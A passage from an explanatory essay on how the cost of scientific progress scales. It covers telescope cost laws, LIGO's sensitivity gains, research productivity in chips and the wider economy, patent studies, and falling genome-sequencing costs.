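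Newer telescopes were cheaper for their size. Older ones turned on an axis parallel to the Earth's, which made it easy to follow the stars but required a bulky mount. Computer control allowed a more compact mount that turns horizontally and vertically. Mirrors became thinner and more strongly curved, and the stronger curve shortened the telescope so that it could fit in a smaller dome. The 10-metre Keck I telescope in Hawaii also has a mirror made of 36 segments. Keck has almost four times the mirror area of the 5.1-metre Hale Telescope in California, which opened in 1948, but it weighs 273 tons, compared with 482 for the Hale. Per square metre of mirror, Keck uses about a seventh of the material and cost about 60% as much.

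According to van Belle and colleagues, each new family of techniques cuts the cost of a telescope of a given size by a factor of two or three, but the cost still rises steeply with diameter (D). One reason is that the dome's volume grows as D³, so doubling every dimension of the telescope makes the dome's volume eight times larger. Another is that gravity pulls on the mirror from a different direction whenever the telescope tilts. For a larger mirror, the structure that keeps it in shape has to be deeper as well as wider, so the cost of that structure also tends towards D³.

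Both problems disappear in orbit, where there is no weather and almost no effective weight. Van Belle and colleagues therefore expected the cost of space telescopes to grow only as D², so that above a certain size they would be cheaper than equally large telescopes on the ground. With the technology of the time, however, that size was 300 metres in diameter, at which either telescope would cost $100 billion.

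*Cost Scaling Laws and Their Origin* gives cost-scaling exponents of 2.37 and 2.63 for older telescopes. But Meinel (1979), in *Cost Scaling Laws Applicable To Very Large Optical Telescopes*, found an exponent close to 2.0 for telescopes of comparable sophistication. Part of the steeper rise in cost may therefore be due to better equipment on larger telescopes rather than their size.

NASA engineers obtained still lower exponents by counting only the cost of the mirrors and the structure that holds them. *Towards a multi-variable parametric cost model for ground and space telescopes* (Stahl and Henrichs, 2016) proposed that this cost grows as D^1.75, halves about every 20 years, and is 50 to 100 times higher in space than on the ground. It described the combined model as engineering intuition based on earlier fits. *Parametric Cost Model for Ground and Space Telescopes* (Stahl and Allison,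 2020) later fitted one formula to 47 telescopes and found an exponent of 1.7, a halving time of about 25 years, and a cost about 30 times higher in space.

| Costs counted | Exponent | Cost of doubling the diameter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telescope, dome and site, before 1980 | 2.77 | 6.8 times |
| Telescope, dome and site, after 1980 | 2.46 | 5.5 times |
| Telescopes of comparable sophistication, 1979 study | 2.0 | 4 times |
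| Mirrors and supporting structure only, 2020 study | 1.7 | 3.2 times |

These results are compatible, because the NASA models leave out the dome, one of the parts whose cost should rise most steeply with size. The models also adjust for the year of development. Larger telescopes tend to be newer and use better technology, so without that adjustment, cost appears to rise less steeply with size than it does. The collider cost formula has the same problem.

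Segmented mirrors may save less money than Keck's example suggests. The 18 segments of the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) cost an estimated 63% as much as a single mirror of similar size. But they needed a more complex support structure, and Stahl and Henrichs conclude that the complete mirror assembly was no cheaper than usual for its size. For a 30-metre mirror on the ground, engineers have little choice but to use segments, because a single piece that large would be almost impossible to cast or transport.

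Dividing a mirror into segments does allow mass production. For JWST, the work needed to polish a segment fell by about 16% each time the number made doubled. If the same rate held for the 798 segments of Europe's Extremely Large Telescope (ELT), the last would take about a fifth as much work to polish as the first. Rescher argued that frontier research benefits little from repetition, but much of the repetition here occurs in building a single frontier instrument.

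### The cost of one observation

A wider mirror can greatly shorten the exposure needed to detect a faint star. Suppose the star is much fainter than the glow of the surrounding sky. Doubling the mirror's diameter collects four times as much light from the star. It also collects four times as much light from each patch of sky, but at the diffraction limit the star's image covers only a quarter as much sky, so the total background stays the same. The signal is now four times stronger against the same noise. The smaller telescope would need 16 times the exposure to achieve the same improvement, because the signal-to-noise ratio grows only with the square root of time. The exposure needed therefore falls as 1/D⁴, where D is the mirror's diameter.

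Without adaptive optics, the star's image does not shrink as the mirror diameter D increases, so the exposure time falls only as 1/D². The next table compares a hypothetical 4-metre telescope that costs $50 million with 8-metre telescopes that cost 5.5 times as much. Each telescope spends 40,000 hours observing similar faint stars. In each comparison, both telescopes work either at their own diffraction limits or without correction.

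| | 4 m | 8 m, diffraction limit | 8 m, no correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Construction cost | $50 million | $275 million | $275 million |
| Hours per star | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Stars observed | 2,500 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Construction cost per star | $20,000 | about $6,900 | $27,500 |

Doubling the diameter of a telescope with adaptive optics raises its total cost more than fivefold but lowers the cost of each observation by about two thirds. Without adaptive optics, each observation becomes more expensive. The full saving applies only to faint, point-like objects. For a galaxy spread over a large patch of sky, or a star brighter than the background, doubling the diameter cuts the exposure time only to about a quarter.

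Adaptive optics also works best in infrared light and close to a bright reference star. In *New challenges for Adaptive Optics*, Le Louarn, Hubin and colleagues calculated that a 100-metre telescope could make sharp images in visible light, but only in a tiny fraction of the sky if it used a single natural reference star. Using several reference stars and up to three deformable mirrors could make the corrected field up to eight times larger.

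Better equipment can sometimes replace a wider mirror. Lick Observatory's *Point Source Limiting Magnitudes* predicted that a new adaptive optics system and camera on its 3-metre telescope would reach a given signal quality 10 to 13 times faster than the old ones. Under the 1/D⁴ rule, a mirror would have to be almost twice as wide to give the same gain. Electronic detectors brought an even larger improvement. Photographic plates recorded only a few per cent of the light that reached them, while modern detectors record more than 90%. No detector can record more than 100%, so astronomers cannot repeat this gain.

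Longer exposures can also compensate for a smaller mirror, up to a point. For the faintest stars, a 10-metre telescope needs about 240 nights to match one night on a 39-metre telescope. Spending that long on one star is possible but rarely practical, and longer exposures cannot separate two stars that a telescope's diffraction limit blurs together.

### Forecasts and actual costs

The ELT will test these scaling laws at a new size. It is under construction in Chile's Atacama Desert and will have a main mirror 39.3 metres wide (Skai.gr, *ELT*, 2026). More than half of the mirror has arrived in Chile, according to the European Southern Observatory (ESO), which is building the telescope (*More than half of the ELT’s giant mirror is now in Chile*). In 2025, ESO expected first light in 2029.

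The other two giant telescopes are American-led. The Giant Magellan Telescope (GMT), also in Chile, will combine seven 8.4-metre mirrors into one about 25 metres wide. It entered the US National Science Foundation's (NSF) final design phase in June 2025. The Thirty Meter Telescope (TMT) reached the same phase on 2 December 2026. NSF said this did not guarantee construction and that the project was not requesting NSF funding for now.

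The next table compares old forecasts with the latest costs. The forecast for the ELT extends the 2004 forecast for a 30-metre telescope, using the exponent of 2.46 from that forecast.

| Telescope | Forecast | Forecast in 2026 dollars | Actual cost or current estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GMT, 25 m | $130 million for a 25 m telescope (1979) | $0.6 billion | about $2.5 billion |
| TMT, 30 m | $1.4 billion (2004) | $2.7 billion | $2.4 billion to more than $3 billion |
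| ELT, 39 m | $2.7 billion (2004, extended) | $5 billion | about €1.5 billion ($1.7 billion) |
| JWST, 6.5 m, in space | $1–2 billion (2004) | $2–4 billion | about $10 billion |

The 2004 cost forecast was close for the TMT but about three times too high for the ELT. Van Belle and colleagues had expected the next family of techniques to cut costs by a factor of two to three, which may explain much of the ELT's lower price. It doesn't explain why the 39-metre ELT costs less than the 30-metre TMT. Differences in accounting, organization and delay evidently matter as much as size at this scale.

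The TMT shows how much institutions can matter. Thousands of Native Hawaiians and their supporters blocked construction on Mauna Kea in 2019, and the project has been stalled since. *TMT Doubles Down On Mauna Kea, Declines Spain’s $1B Proposal* (Dayton, 2026) reports that Spain offered €400 million and another €600 million in loans to bring the telescope to the Canary Islands, but the TMT's partners could not agree to accept. A vote by the University of Hawaii's regents in November opened a new path to building on Mauna Kea, though *Thirty Meter Telescope Gets New Life With Hawaiʻi Regents’ Vote* (Dayton, 2026) notes that funding is still an obstacle.

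Larger telescopes also have larger instruments. MICADO, a camera for the ELT, contains filter wheels 1.5 metres across, compared with a few tens of centimetres in most current instruments. Nouwen (2026), in *Groot Nederlands onderdeel voor Extremely Large Telescope klaar*, writes that the mechanism took 18 years to develop and that MICADO should leave for Chile in 2030. Dark sky is also a scarce resource, and the Irish Times' *Giant new telescope to search skies for unknown planets and threats* (2026) reports that the ELT's builders had to fight to protect it.

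JWST cost several times its forecast, but its mirror was not the main reason. Stahl and Allison put the cost of its telescope assembly at $1.38 billion in 2017 dollars, compared with $530 million for the Hubble Space Telescope's. Their model, scaled from Hubble, predicts about $950 million for JWST. The actual cost was about 45% higher, within the model's uncertainty. Across 14 missions, the telescope accounted for only 5 to 15% of the total cost. The instruments, the spacecraft, and the combined management, engineering and safety work each cost more. A law relating cost to mirror size therefore explains little of the cost of a whole space mission.

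The cost of a telescope of a given size did fall in space. The telescope for NASA's Roman mission has a 2.4-metre mirror, as wide as Hubble's, but engineers began developing it almost two decades later. Stahl and Henrichs put its cost at about $250 million, half that of Hubble's after adjusting for inflation. NASA did not pay even this, because the US agency that runs spy satellites had already paid for the telescope and donated it.

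### Discoveries with small telescopes

Some frontier discoveries needed better methods instead of larger mirrors. In 1995 Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz of the Geneva Observatory found the first known planet around a Sun-like star, 51 Pegasi. They used a 1.93-metre telescope in southern France that dated from 1958, although the 10-metre Keck I was already operating. The planet pulls its star back and forth at almost 60 metres per second, which shifts the wavelength of the star's light by about two parts in ten million. A new spectrograph and computer analysis made the shift measurable. American competitors soon found two more planets in data they had already collected.

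In 1999 David Charbonneau and colleagues recorded a planet passing in front of its star for the first time, using a telescope only 10 centimetres wide. The star was bright, and the planet blocked more than 1% of its light, so they needed stable measurements more than a large mirror.

Separate telescopes can also act as one. The diffraction limit of an array depends on the distance between the telescopes, not on the width of each. The Event Horizon Telescope combined existing radio telescopes across the Earth to make the first image of a black hole's shadow, published in 2019. A single dish with the same resolution would be nearly as wide as the planet. The array still needed sensitive dishes to collect enough radio waves, including those at the ALMA observatory in Chile, which cost more than $1 billion.

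These cases weaken Rescher's claim that a new technological level must be more expensive, but small telescopes cannot make every discovery. JWST has observed galaxies as they were less than 300 million years after the Big Bang. The expansion of the universe has stretched their light into the infrared, where the glow of the atmosphere and of a warm telescope would hide it, so observing them required a large, cold telescope in space. Discoveries made with small telescopes can also increase demand for large ones. After finding planets, astronomers wanted to know what their atmospheres contained, and JWST's mirror collects enough light to measure this for many of them.

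### How LIGO extended its reach

Gravitational-wave detectors have improved more than telescopes without becoming larger. A gravitational wave stretches space in one direction while squeezing it in another. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has two detectors in the United States, each with two perpendicular arms 4 kilometres long. A laser beam splits in two, travels repeatedly along the arms between mirrors, and recombines. If one arm becomes longer than the other, the recombined light changes. The first wave LIGO detected, in September 2015, changed the difference between the arms' lengths by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, hundreds of times smaller than the width of a proton. It came from two merging black holes more than a billion light-years away.

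LIGO's original detectors ran from 2002 to 2010 and found no gravitational waves. Engineers then replaced most of the equipment in the same arms, using about $200 million from NSF and further contributions from abroad. They installed heavier mirrors, better isolation from ground vibrations and a more powerful laser, and improvements have continued since. The table gives the average distance at which a detector could register two merging neutron stars.

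| Period | Approximate reach | Volume of space, relative to the original detectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original detectors | 65 million light-years | 1 |
| First run after the upgrade, 2015–16 | 260 million light-years | 64 |
| Fourth run, 2023–25 | 520 million light-years | 512 |

Halving LIGO's noise doubles the distance at which it can detect a merger, because LIGO measures a wave's amplitude, which is inversely proportional to distance. A star's brightness falls faster, with the square of distance. The number of mergers within LIGO's reach grows with the volume of space it covers, which is proportional to the cube of that reach, so doubling the reach brings, on average, eight times as many detections.

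LIGO detected three mergers in about four months in 2015–16. In the first eight months of its fourth run, it and its partner detectors found 128, or about one every two days. The detectors' reach had doubled, which accounts for roughly an eightfold increase in the rate. Much of the remaining increase probably came from longer operating time and better searches, although three events are too few for a precise comparison.

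Squeezed light produced part of the improvement. Photons arrive at random intervals, which creates noise even with a perfect laser. Quantum mechanics prevents engineers from eliminating uncertainty in both the light's phase (the position of its crests and troughs) and its amplitude, but squeezing the light reduces one uncertainty by increasing the other. LIGO mainly needs a precise phase, so its engineers accept more uncertainty in the amplitude. From 2019, squeezed light increased the reach of LIGO's two detectors by 12% and 14%, which raised the expected number of detections by about 40% and 50%.

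The extra uncertainty in amplitude makes the pressure of the light on the mirrors fluctuate more, which adds noise at low frequencies. In 2023 engineers added a 300-metre optical cavity at each site to adjust the squeezing for different frequencies. With this adjustment, squeezing increased the volume LIGO could search by up to 65%. A more powerful laser can also reduce photon noise, but halving the noise that way takes four times the power.

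Better detectors can also reveal more in a single event. In January 2025 LIGO, with arms the same length as before, recorded a merger much like its first, in 2015, but with a signal more than three times as clear. The clearer signal let physicists test Stephen Hawking's prediction that the total surface area of black holes never decreases with far greater confidence than in 2015.

### Why its successors would be longer

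Physicists have designs for further upgrades, but each remaining gain is harder to achieve. Squeezing, for example, works only if the detector loses almost no light. If it loses 10%, ordinary quantum noise replaces the lost light, and the noise power cannot fall below 10% of its normal level.

Longer arms avoid many of these difficulties. A given wave changes the length of a 40-kilometre arm ten times as much as it changes a 4-kilometre arm, while ground vibrations and the thermal motion of the mirrors do not grow with arm length. The same equipment can therefore detect much weaker waves. Cosmic Explorer, a proposed American successor to LIGO, would have one detector with 40-kilometre arms and another with 20-kilometre arms. Europe's proposed Einstein Telescope would use underground arms of 10 or 15 kilometres. Each project would cost roughly $1 billion to $2 billion, according to early estimates.

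Cosmic Explorer might detect 100,000 black-hole mergers a year, hundreds of times as many as LIGO does now, so its cost per detection would be far lower. The cube rule would eventually fail, because once a detector can register most mergers in the observable universe, greater sensitivity adds few more. Much of the scientific value would come from detecting more distant mergers. Waves from before the first stars formed, for example, would be strong evidence that some black holes did not come from stars.

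A longer detector does not always require more material. LIGO's laser beams need a vacuum, so longer arms on Earth need longer steel tubes, but a detector in space needs no tubes because space is already a vacuum. The European Space Agency plans to launch LISA in the mid-2030s, with three spacecraft exchanging laser beams over 2.5 million kilometres. Its arms would be more than 600,000 times as long as LIGO's, but its expected cost is of the same order as Cosmic Explorer's. LISA could not replace a detector on Earth, because it would measure waves of much lower frequency, such as those from pairs of black holes millions of times as massive as the Sun.

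## Computer chips and the finding that ideas are getting harder to find

A computer chip contains tiny electrical switches called transistors. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 of them in 1971, and the largest processors now have more than 100 billion. For most of that time, the number on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern called Moore's law after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore.

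Computer chips are the best-known example of progress that takes more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with progress in chips, farming, medicine, individual firms and the US economy. In nearly every case, effort had grown enormously while progress had stayed steady or slowed.

### Measuring research productivity

The argument starts from a simple equation:

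growth rate = research productivity × effective researchers

Research productivity is defined as the growth rate divided by the number of effective researchers. If 100 researchers improve a technology by 5% a year, and a generation later it takes 200 to achieve the same 5%, research productivity has halved. Economists can test whether research productivity stays constant. Paul Romer's influential 1990 model of economic growth assumed that it does, and so did many later models. In these models, a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing by the same percentage forever.

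Ideas have no natural unit, so Bloom and colleagues count each improvement of a fixed percentage as one idea. A technology that improves by the same percentage every year therefore represents a constant flow of ideas.

The number of effective researchers is research spending divided by the average wage of highly educated workers. Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find?* gives an example in inflation-adjusted dollars. An industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. It has 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half the money goes to equipment and materials, it employs 500 actual researchers.

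### Eighteen times the researchers

Doubling chip density every two years is equivalent to continuous growth of about 35% a year. To estimate the research effort behind this growth, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of chipmakers and their equipment suppliers, then divided the total by wages. Effort grew more than 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since chip density grew at a constant rate, research productivity must have fallen by the same factor.

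Dividing the natural logarithm of 18, which is 2.89, by 43 years gives a yearly decline of 6.7%, or 6.8% with the unrounded factor. At this rate, research productivity halves about every ten years, and each doubling of chip density takes about 15% more researchers than the one before.

The January 2017 draft gave a much larger increase in effort, 78-fold rather than 18-fold. It left out chip research at IBM, AT&T, Toshiba, Hitachi and other large companies because the economists could not yet separate it from those companies' other research. Many of these companies were already important in 1971, when the specialized chipmakers were small, so the omission made early effort look too low. Intel accounted for 2.7% of the 1971 total in the draft but only 0.4% in the published version, so the published estimate for 1971 was about seven times the draft's. The fall from 78 to 18 implies that the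 published estimate for 2014 was only about one and a half times the draft's.

The direction of the trend is much more certain than its size. Even within the draft, the increase ranged from 25-fold to 89-fold, depending on which groups of companies the economists included. For Intel alone it was 1,265-fold, because Intel was only three years old in 1971.

The blog Nintil points out that Intel dominates the recent spending totals, which also include companies such as Broadcom that may never have made a chip that advanced Moore's law. Some companies may have become worse at research, but Intel fell behind its Taiwanese rival TSMC only in the late 2010s, after most of the period studied, and this could not explain similar declines in other industries.

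### Crops, medicine, firms and the whole economy

The next table gives the yearly change in research productivity for most of the other cases.

| Field | Measure of progress | Period | Yearly change in research productivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corn | yield per acre | 1969–2009 | −9.9% (breeding research only), −6.2% (with crop protection) |
| Soybeans | yield per acre | 1969–2009 | −7.3% (breeding only), −4.4% (with crop protection) |
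| Wheat | yield per acre | 1969–2009 | −6.1% (breeding only), −3.3% (with crop protection) |
| Cotton | yield per acre | 1969–2009 | −3.4% (breeding only), +1.3% (with crop protection) |
| All cancers | years of life saved | 1975–2006 | −5.7% (per clinical trial), −0.6% (per publication) |
| Heart disease | years of life saved | 1968–2011 | −7.2% (per clinical trial), −3.7% (per publication) |
| US public companies | growth in sales | three decades | −11.1% |
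| US economy | total factor productivity | 1930–2015 | about −5% |

Cotton is the only crop for which research productivity rose on either measure. On two of the cancer measures, research productivity rose substantially from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then fell, so research in a field can get easier before it gets harder. New drugs per effective researcher also fell, by 3.5% a year.

The company figures are less reliable because sales can grow when a firm enters a new market, and because the main sample leaves out decades in which a firm's sales shrank. However, replacing low and negative growth rates with 1% instead of dropping them changed the result only slightly, from −11.1% to −10.3% a year.

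Total factor productivity measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. Since the 1930s, US research effort has risen by a factor of 23 and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Slower economic growth accounts for less than a factor of two of this decline. At the average rate of decline, the United States has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep total factor productivity growing at the same pace.

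Alexey Guzey and Eirik Rischel object that most progress comes from new kinds of technology, not from improving old ones. For example, people invented cars instead of breeding ever-faster horses. Research on each technology could then become less productive without progress as a whole becoming harder. But research productivity also declines when measured by total factor productivity or years of life saved, which both include the benefits of entirely new technologies. Clancy cautions that total factor productivity also changes for reasons unrelated to technology. In the United States, for example, consumers have spent more on services and workers have moved between regions less often.

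### From research effort to energy and materials

Like other measures of research effort, these figures don't measure how much energy or material the research used. In Clancy's example, the number of effective researchers stays at 1,000 while spending on equipment and materials rises from $10 million to $40 million. If equipment and material prices have only kept up with inflation, the industry is buying four times as much. Energy per idea could therefore have risen or fallen while research effort increased 18-fold.

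Chip factories provide more direct evidence. Engineers make transistors by projecting patterns onto silicon with light, and finer patterns generally need shorter wavelengths, much as colliders need higher energies to resolve finer details. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the previous generation. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. They cost roughly $200 million each, and the newest model costs nearly twice that. A machine draws more than a megawatt of electricity to produce a few hundred watts of usable light.

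A leading chip factory cost about $1 billion in the mid-1990s and about $20 billion in the early 2020s. Few companies can still afford one. Around 25 companies made chips with the most advanced technology in the early 2000s, but only TSMC, Samsung and Intel do now.

Transistors became much cheaper anyway. Intel's Pentium Pro of 1995 had about 18,000 transistors per square millimetre, and Apple's M1 of 2020 had about 134 million. If both factories processed the same area of silicon, the factory cost per transistor fell more than 300-fold. Newer factories usually process more silicon, which makes the real fall larger.

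Electricity use follows a similar pattern. TSMC used about 25 TWh in 2023, some 20 times as much as CERN uses in a year when the LHC is running. Engineers at imec, a Belgian research centre, estimated in 2020 that processing one silicon wafer would take about 3.5 times as much electricity for the 2-nanometre generation as for the 28-nanometre generation of around 2011. But the newer wafer holds at least 20 times as many transistors, so the electricity needed to make each transistor falls by more than 80%.

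Most of this electricity goes into making chips for sale. Research uses much less, although engineers need the same expensive machines to develop each new generation of chips. The industry can afford this development because it sells more than a trillion chips and other semiconductor parts a year. Scientists who buy a few thousand pay only a tiny part of the development cost.

### Energy per calculation

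The energy used by one calculation has fallen far more than the cost of a chip factory has risen. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, drew about 150 kilowatts and could do 5,000 additions a second, or 30 joules per addition. Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 draws up to 700 watts and can do nearly 1,000 trillion low-precision operations a second. That is about 0.7 trillionths of a joule per operation, some 40 trillion times less than ENIAC used per addition. The two operations differ, but this explains only a small part of the gap.

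Until the mid-2000s, shrinking transistors greatly reduced the energy needed to switch them. This energy is proportional to C × V², where C is the transistor's capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) and V is the voltage. Halving a transistor's dimensions roughly halved its capacitance and let engineers halve the voltage, which cut the energy to about an eighth. Then voltages became so low that transistors leaked current even when switched off. Engineers could no longer reduce the voltage in step with size, so halving the dimensions saved much less energy.

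Jonathan Koomey and colleagues estimated in 2011 that the number of calculations per kilowatt-hour had doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1940s. Later estimates put the doubling time after 2000 at about 2.6 years. Specialized chips have since provided much of the improvement, partly by using less precise numbers.

Computer chips still use far more energy than the physical minimum. Under a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961, erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. An H100 operation uses more than 200 million times that. One operation erases many bits, so the possible saving is smaller than this ratio suggests, and today's kind of transistor will probably reach practical limits before it reaches this minimum.

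Transistor density does not capture these gains. Clancy cites the semiconductor engineer Henry Kressel, who argues that much chip research aims to improve energy efficiency and other qualities besides density. Counting all of that research as effort but only density as output makes research productivity look too low. But this would explain an 18-fold decline in productivity only if a rapidly growing share of research had gone to the other improvements.

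More efficient chips have not reduced the total electricity that computing uses, which is an example of the rebound effect. Data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity, and their consumption was growing quickly, partly because of AI.

### Percentage growth as a benchmark

DeLong (2017), in *Should-Read*, accepted that progress had become harder by the economists' measure but asked why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. The choice of benchmark matters for American corn, where yields rose from roughly 100 to 150 bushels per acre between 1980 and 2008 while research effort stayed about the same. The yearly gain was fairly steady at 1.5 bushels, but it fell from 1.5% to 1% of the yield, so research productivity fell by a third by Bloom's measure.

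Measuring progress by the number of transistors added each year, rather than by percentage growth, reverses the result for chips. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies both the number of transistors on a chip and the number added each year by about 3 million. If research effort grew 18-fold over that period, each researcher in 2014 accounted for more than 160,000 times as many added transistors as a researcher in 1971.

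Bloom and colleagues largely concede the point about wording, writing that in some ways a more accurate title would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They chose percentage growth because they wanted to test the prediction, made by growth models, that a constant number of researchers can sustain it. The benchmark is reasonable for that purpose, but it doesn't follow that a doubling of transistors is always worth the same amount of knowledge. Rescher's logarithmic law depends on a similar choice.

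The prediction is also so far off that the exact benchmark matters little. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* quotes an illustration by the writer Scott Alexander: if growth had risen in proportion to the number of researchers since 1930, the US economy would now grow by about 50% a year.

### Harder ideas without stagnation

Romer's model is a special case of a more general equation, which builds on work by Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors:

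dA/dt = αS^λA^φ

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how much it improves per year, S is the number of effective researchers, and α is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the improvement. Existing technology helps further research if the exponent φ is positive, for instance by providing better tools, and hinders it if φ is negative, perhaps because the easy discoveries are gone or because researchers have to learn more before they can contribute.

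Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, αS^λA^(φ−1). In Romer's case, λ and φ are both 1, so A disappears from the right-hand side and a constant S gives constant percentage growth. If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as technology improves unless S grows.

If φ = 0 and λ = 1, a fixed group of researchers adds the same amount to technology each year. Suppose technology starts at 100 and they add 2 units a year, which is initially 2% growth. After 100 years technology has reached 300, and 2 units is only 0.67% growth. Research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, has fallen by two thirds, though progress has not slowed in absolute terms. To keep growth at 2%, the number of researchers would have to grow by 2% a year.

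The next table repeats the calculation for other values of φ. The working paper's estimates imply a φ of about 0.8 for chips and −2.4 for the US economy. In every row, technology starts at 100 and grows by 2% in the first year.

| φ | Technology after 100 years with constant effort | Yearly gain by then | Growth rate by then | Growth in effort needed to keep 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (Romer's model) | 739 | 14.8 | 2% | none |
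| 0.8 (chips) | 538 | 7.7 | 1.4% | 0.4% a year |
| 0 | 300 | 2 | 0.67% | 2% a year |
| −2.4 (US economy) | 183 | 0.5 | 0.26% | 6.8% a year |

Even in the last row, technology keeps improving, though very slowly, and never reaches a ceiling. When ideas get harder to find, the result is stagnation only in the sense of slower growth, and only if research effort doesn't grow fast enough. If λ is 0.5 instead of 1, effort has to grow twice as fast to compensate. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 but note that research productivity would still be falling if their growth rates for research effort were halved.

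Chips have the weakest diminishing returns of the cases the economists estimated. Research productivity for chips fell quickly only because chip density grew so fast. Each doubling of density reduced research productivity by about 13%, whereas in the economy as a whole, a doubling of total factor productivity would reduce it by about 90%.

The equation is also closely related to Rescher's law. If λ is 1 and φ is below 1, technology eventually grows as total past effort raised to the power 1/(1 − φ), so the logarithm of technology is proportional to the logarithm of effort. If each doubling of technology counts as an equal step of knowledge, this is Rescher's formula with a different constant for each field. On the estimates above, ten times the total past effort makes chips about 100,000 times as dense but only doubles the productivity of the economy.

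### More patents per dollar

Counting patents instead of measuring growth gives a different result. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, matched US patents to data on nearly all private employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose by about 50%. The effect of extra spending also grew, with a 10% increase in a firm's research spending bringing about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and almost 5% more in the 2010s.

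One reason for the difference is the choice of firms. Patents per research dollar ended slightly lower than they began among publicly traded companies, the group that Bloom and colleagues studied. These companies' share of US patents fell from 63% to 55%, so studies limited to them miss a growing part of American invention. Manufacturers' share of the most novel patents fell even more, from 73% in the 1970s to 12% in the 2010s.

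Fort and colleagues also found that patents had not become less useful to the firms that own them. In the earliest period, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. By 2012–17 the difference was 3.7 points. However, the part of growth that a firm's own patents did not explain rose until the early 1990s and then declined. This decline might mean that firms now benefit less from each other's ideas, for example because large companies keep competitors from using them. Asterisk magazine similarly suggests that ideas may be harder to sell rather than harder to find.

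The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth per researcher, while Fort and colleagues count patents. In the general equation, rising output per researcher means φ is above 0, and falling percentage growth per researcher means φ is below 1. Any value between 0 and 1 fits both findings, including the 0.8 estimated for chips. The estimate of −2.4 for the US economy doesn't fit, but Fort and colleagues would attribute much of the economy's disappointing growth to something other than a shortage of ideas.

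*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, published by EIG, the American think tank where Goldschlag works, argues that a large supply of AI researchers could restore rapid productivity growth if Bloom and colleagues are right. Adding researchers will help less if the obstacle lies between invention and economic growth.

Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas because firms keep some inventions secret, patent others mainly to block competitors, and respond to changes in patent law. Fort and colleagues also counted citations from other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both rose relative to research spending, although breakthroughs per dollar surged with personal computers and the internet and then fell back. One test gives some support to the view that ideas are getting harder to find, because the average number of patents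 per firm declined over time after controlling for research spending. Most of their 18 tests of this kind showed no such trend.

Patents are an even worse measure of frontier discovery. A slightly better phone hinge can add several patents to the count, but the discoveries of the Higgs boson and gravitational waves added none, because US law does not allow patents on laws of nature.

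## Genome sequencing, protein structures and new drugs

Biology has both one of the fastest-falling and one of the fastest-rising unit costs in science. Between 2001 and 2022, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell about 180,000-fold. Between 1950 and 2010, the cost of developing a new drug rose about 100-fold after inflation, even though many of the tools drug companies use became much cheaper.

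### The price of a human genome

A genome is the complete DNA of an organism. It stores information in the order of chemical units called bases, which come in four types. One copy of the human genome has about 3 billion bases. Sequencing a genome means working out the order of its bases.

The Human Genome Project, an international effort that ran from 1990 to 2003, produced the first human genome sequence. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) estimates that this sequence cost $500 million to $1 billion. NHGRI says the often-quoted figure of $2.7 billion was US spending on the whole project, including bioethics, new technology and the genomes of other species. The table combines NHGRI's estimates with a 2022 figure from DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs* and the latest price for 2026.

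| Year | Cost per genome | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2003 | $500 million to $1 billion | the first sequence, including mapping and corrections |
| 2003 | about $50 million | a hypothetical second sequence of the same quality |
| 2006 | about $14 million | a good draft |
| late 2015 | under $1,500 | a good draft |
| 2022 | $525 | a good draft |
| 2026 | $60 | only the chemicals for a draft |

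The $60 figure exaggerates the recent fall because it leaves out staff, equipment and overheads, which NHGRI's estimates include. The University of Minnesota Genomics Center (UMGC) charges outside customers from $3,688 for a run that can sequence 33 to 40 human genomes, or about $100 each, excluding sample preparation. In August 2026 Human Longevity (2026), an American health company, began selling genome sequencing to the public for $599.

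Later genomes are also easier to sequence. The Human Genome Project had to assemble its sequence almost from nothing, while laboratories now compare each person's DNA with that sequence.

### Reading billions of fragments at once

To sequence a human chromosome, laboratories break many copies of its DNA into fragments, read the fragments, and use a computer to work out where each one belongs in the chromosome. They do this because they can't read the whole chromosome in one step.

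The Human Genome Project used a method that the British biochemist Frederick Sanger had invented in the 1970s. An enzyme copies a DNA fragment many times, and each copy stops at a random point with a coloured dye on its last base. A machine sorts the copies by length in a thin glass tube, and the order of the colours gives the order of the bases. The best machines could read 96 fragments at once, one in each tube, and each fragment was 500 to 600 bases long.

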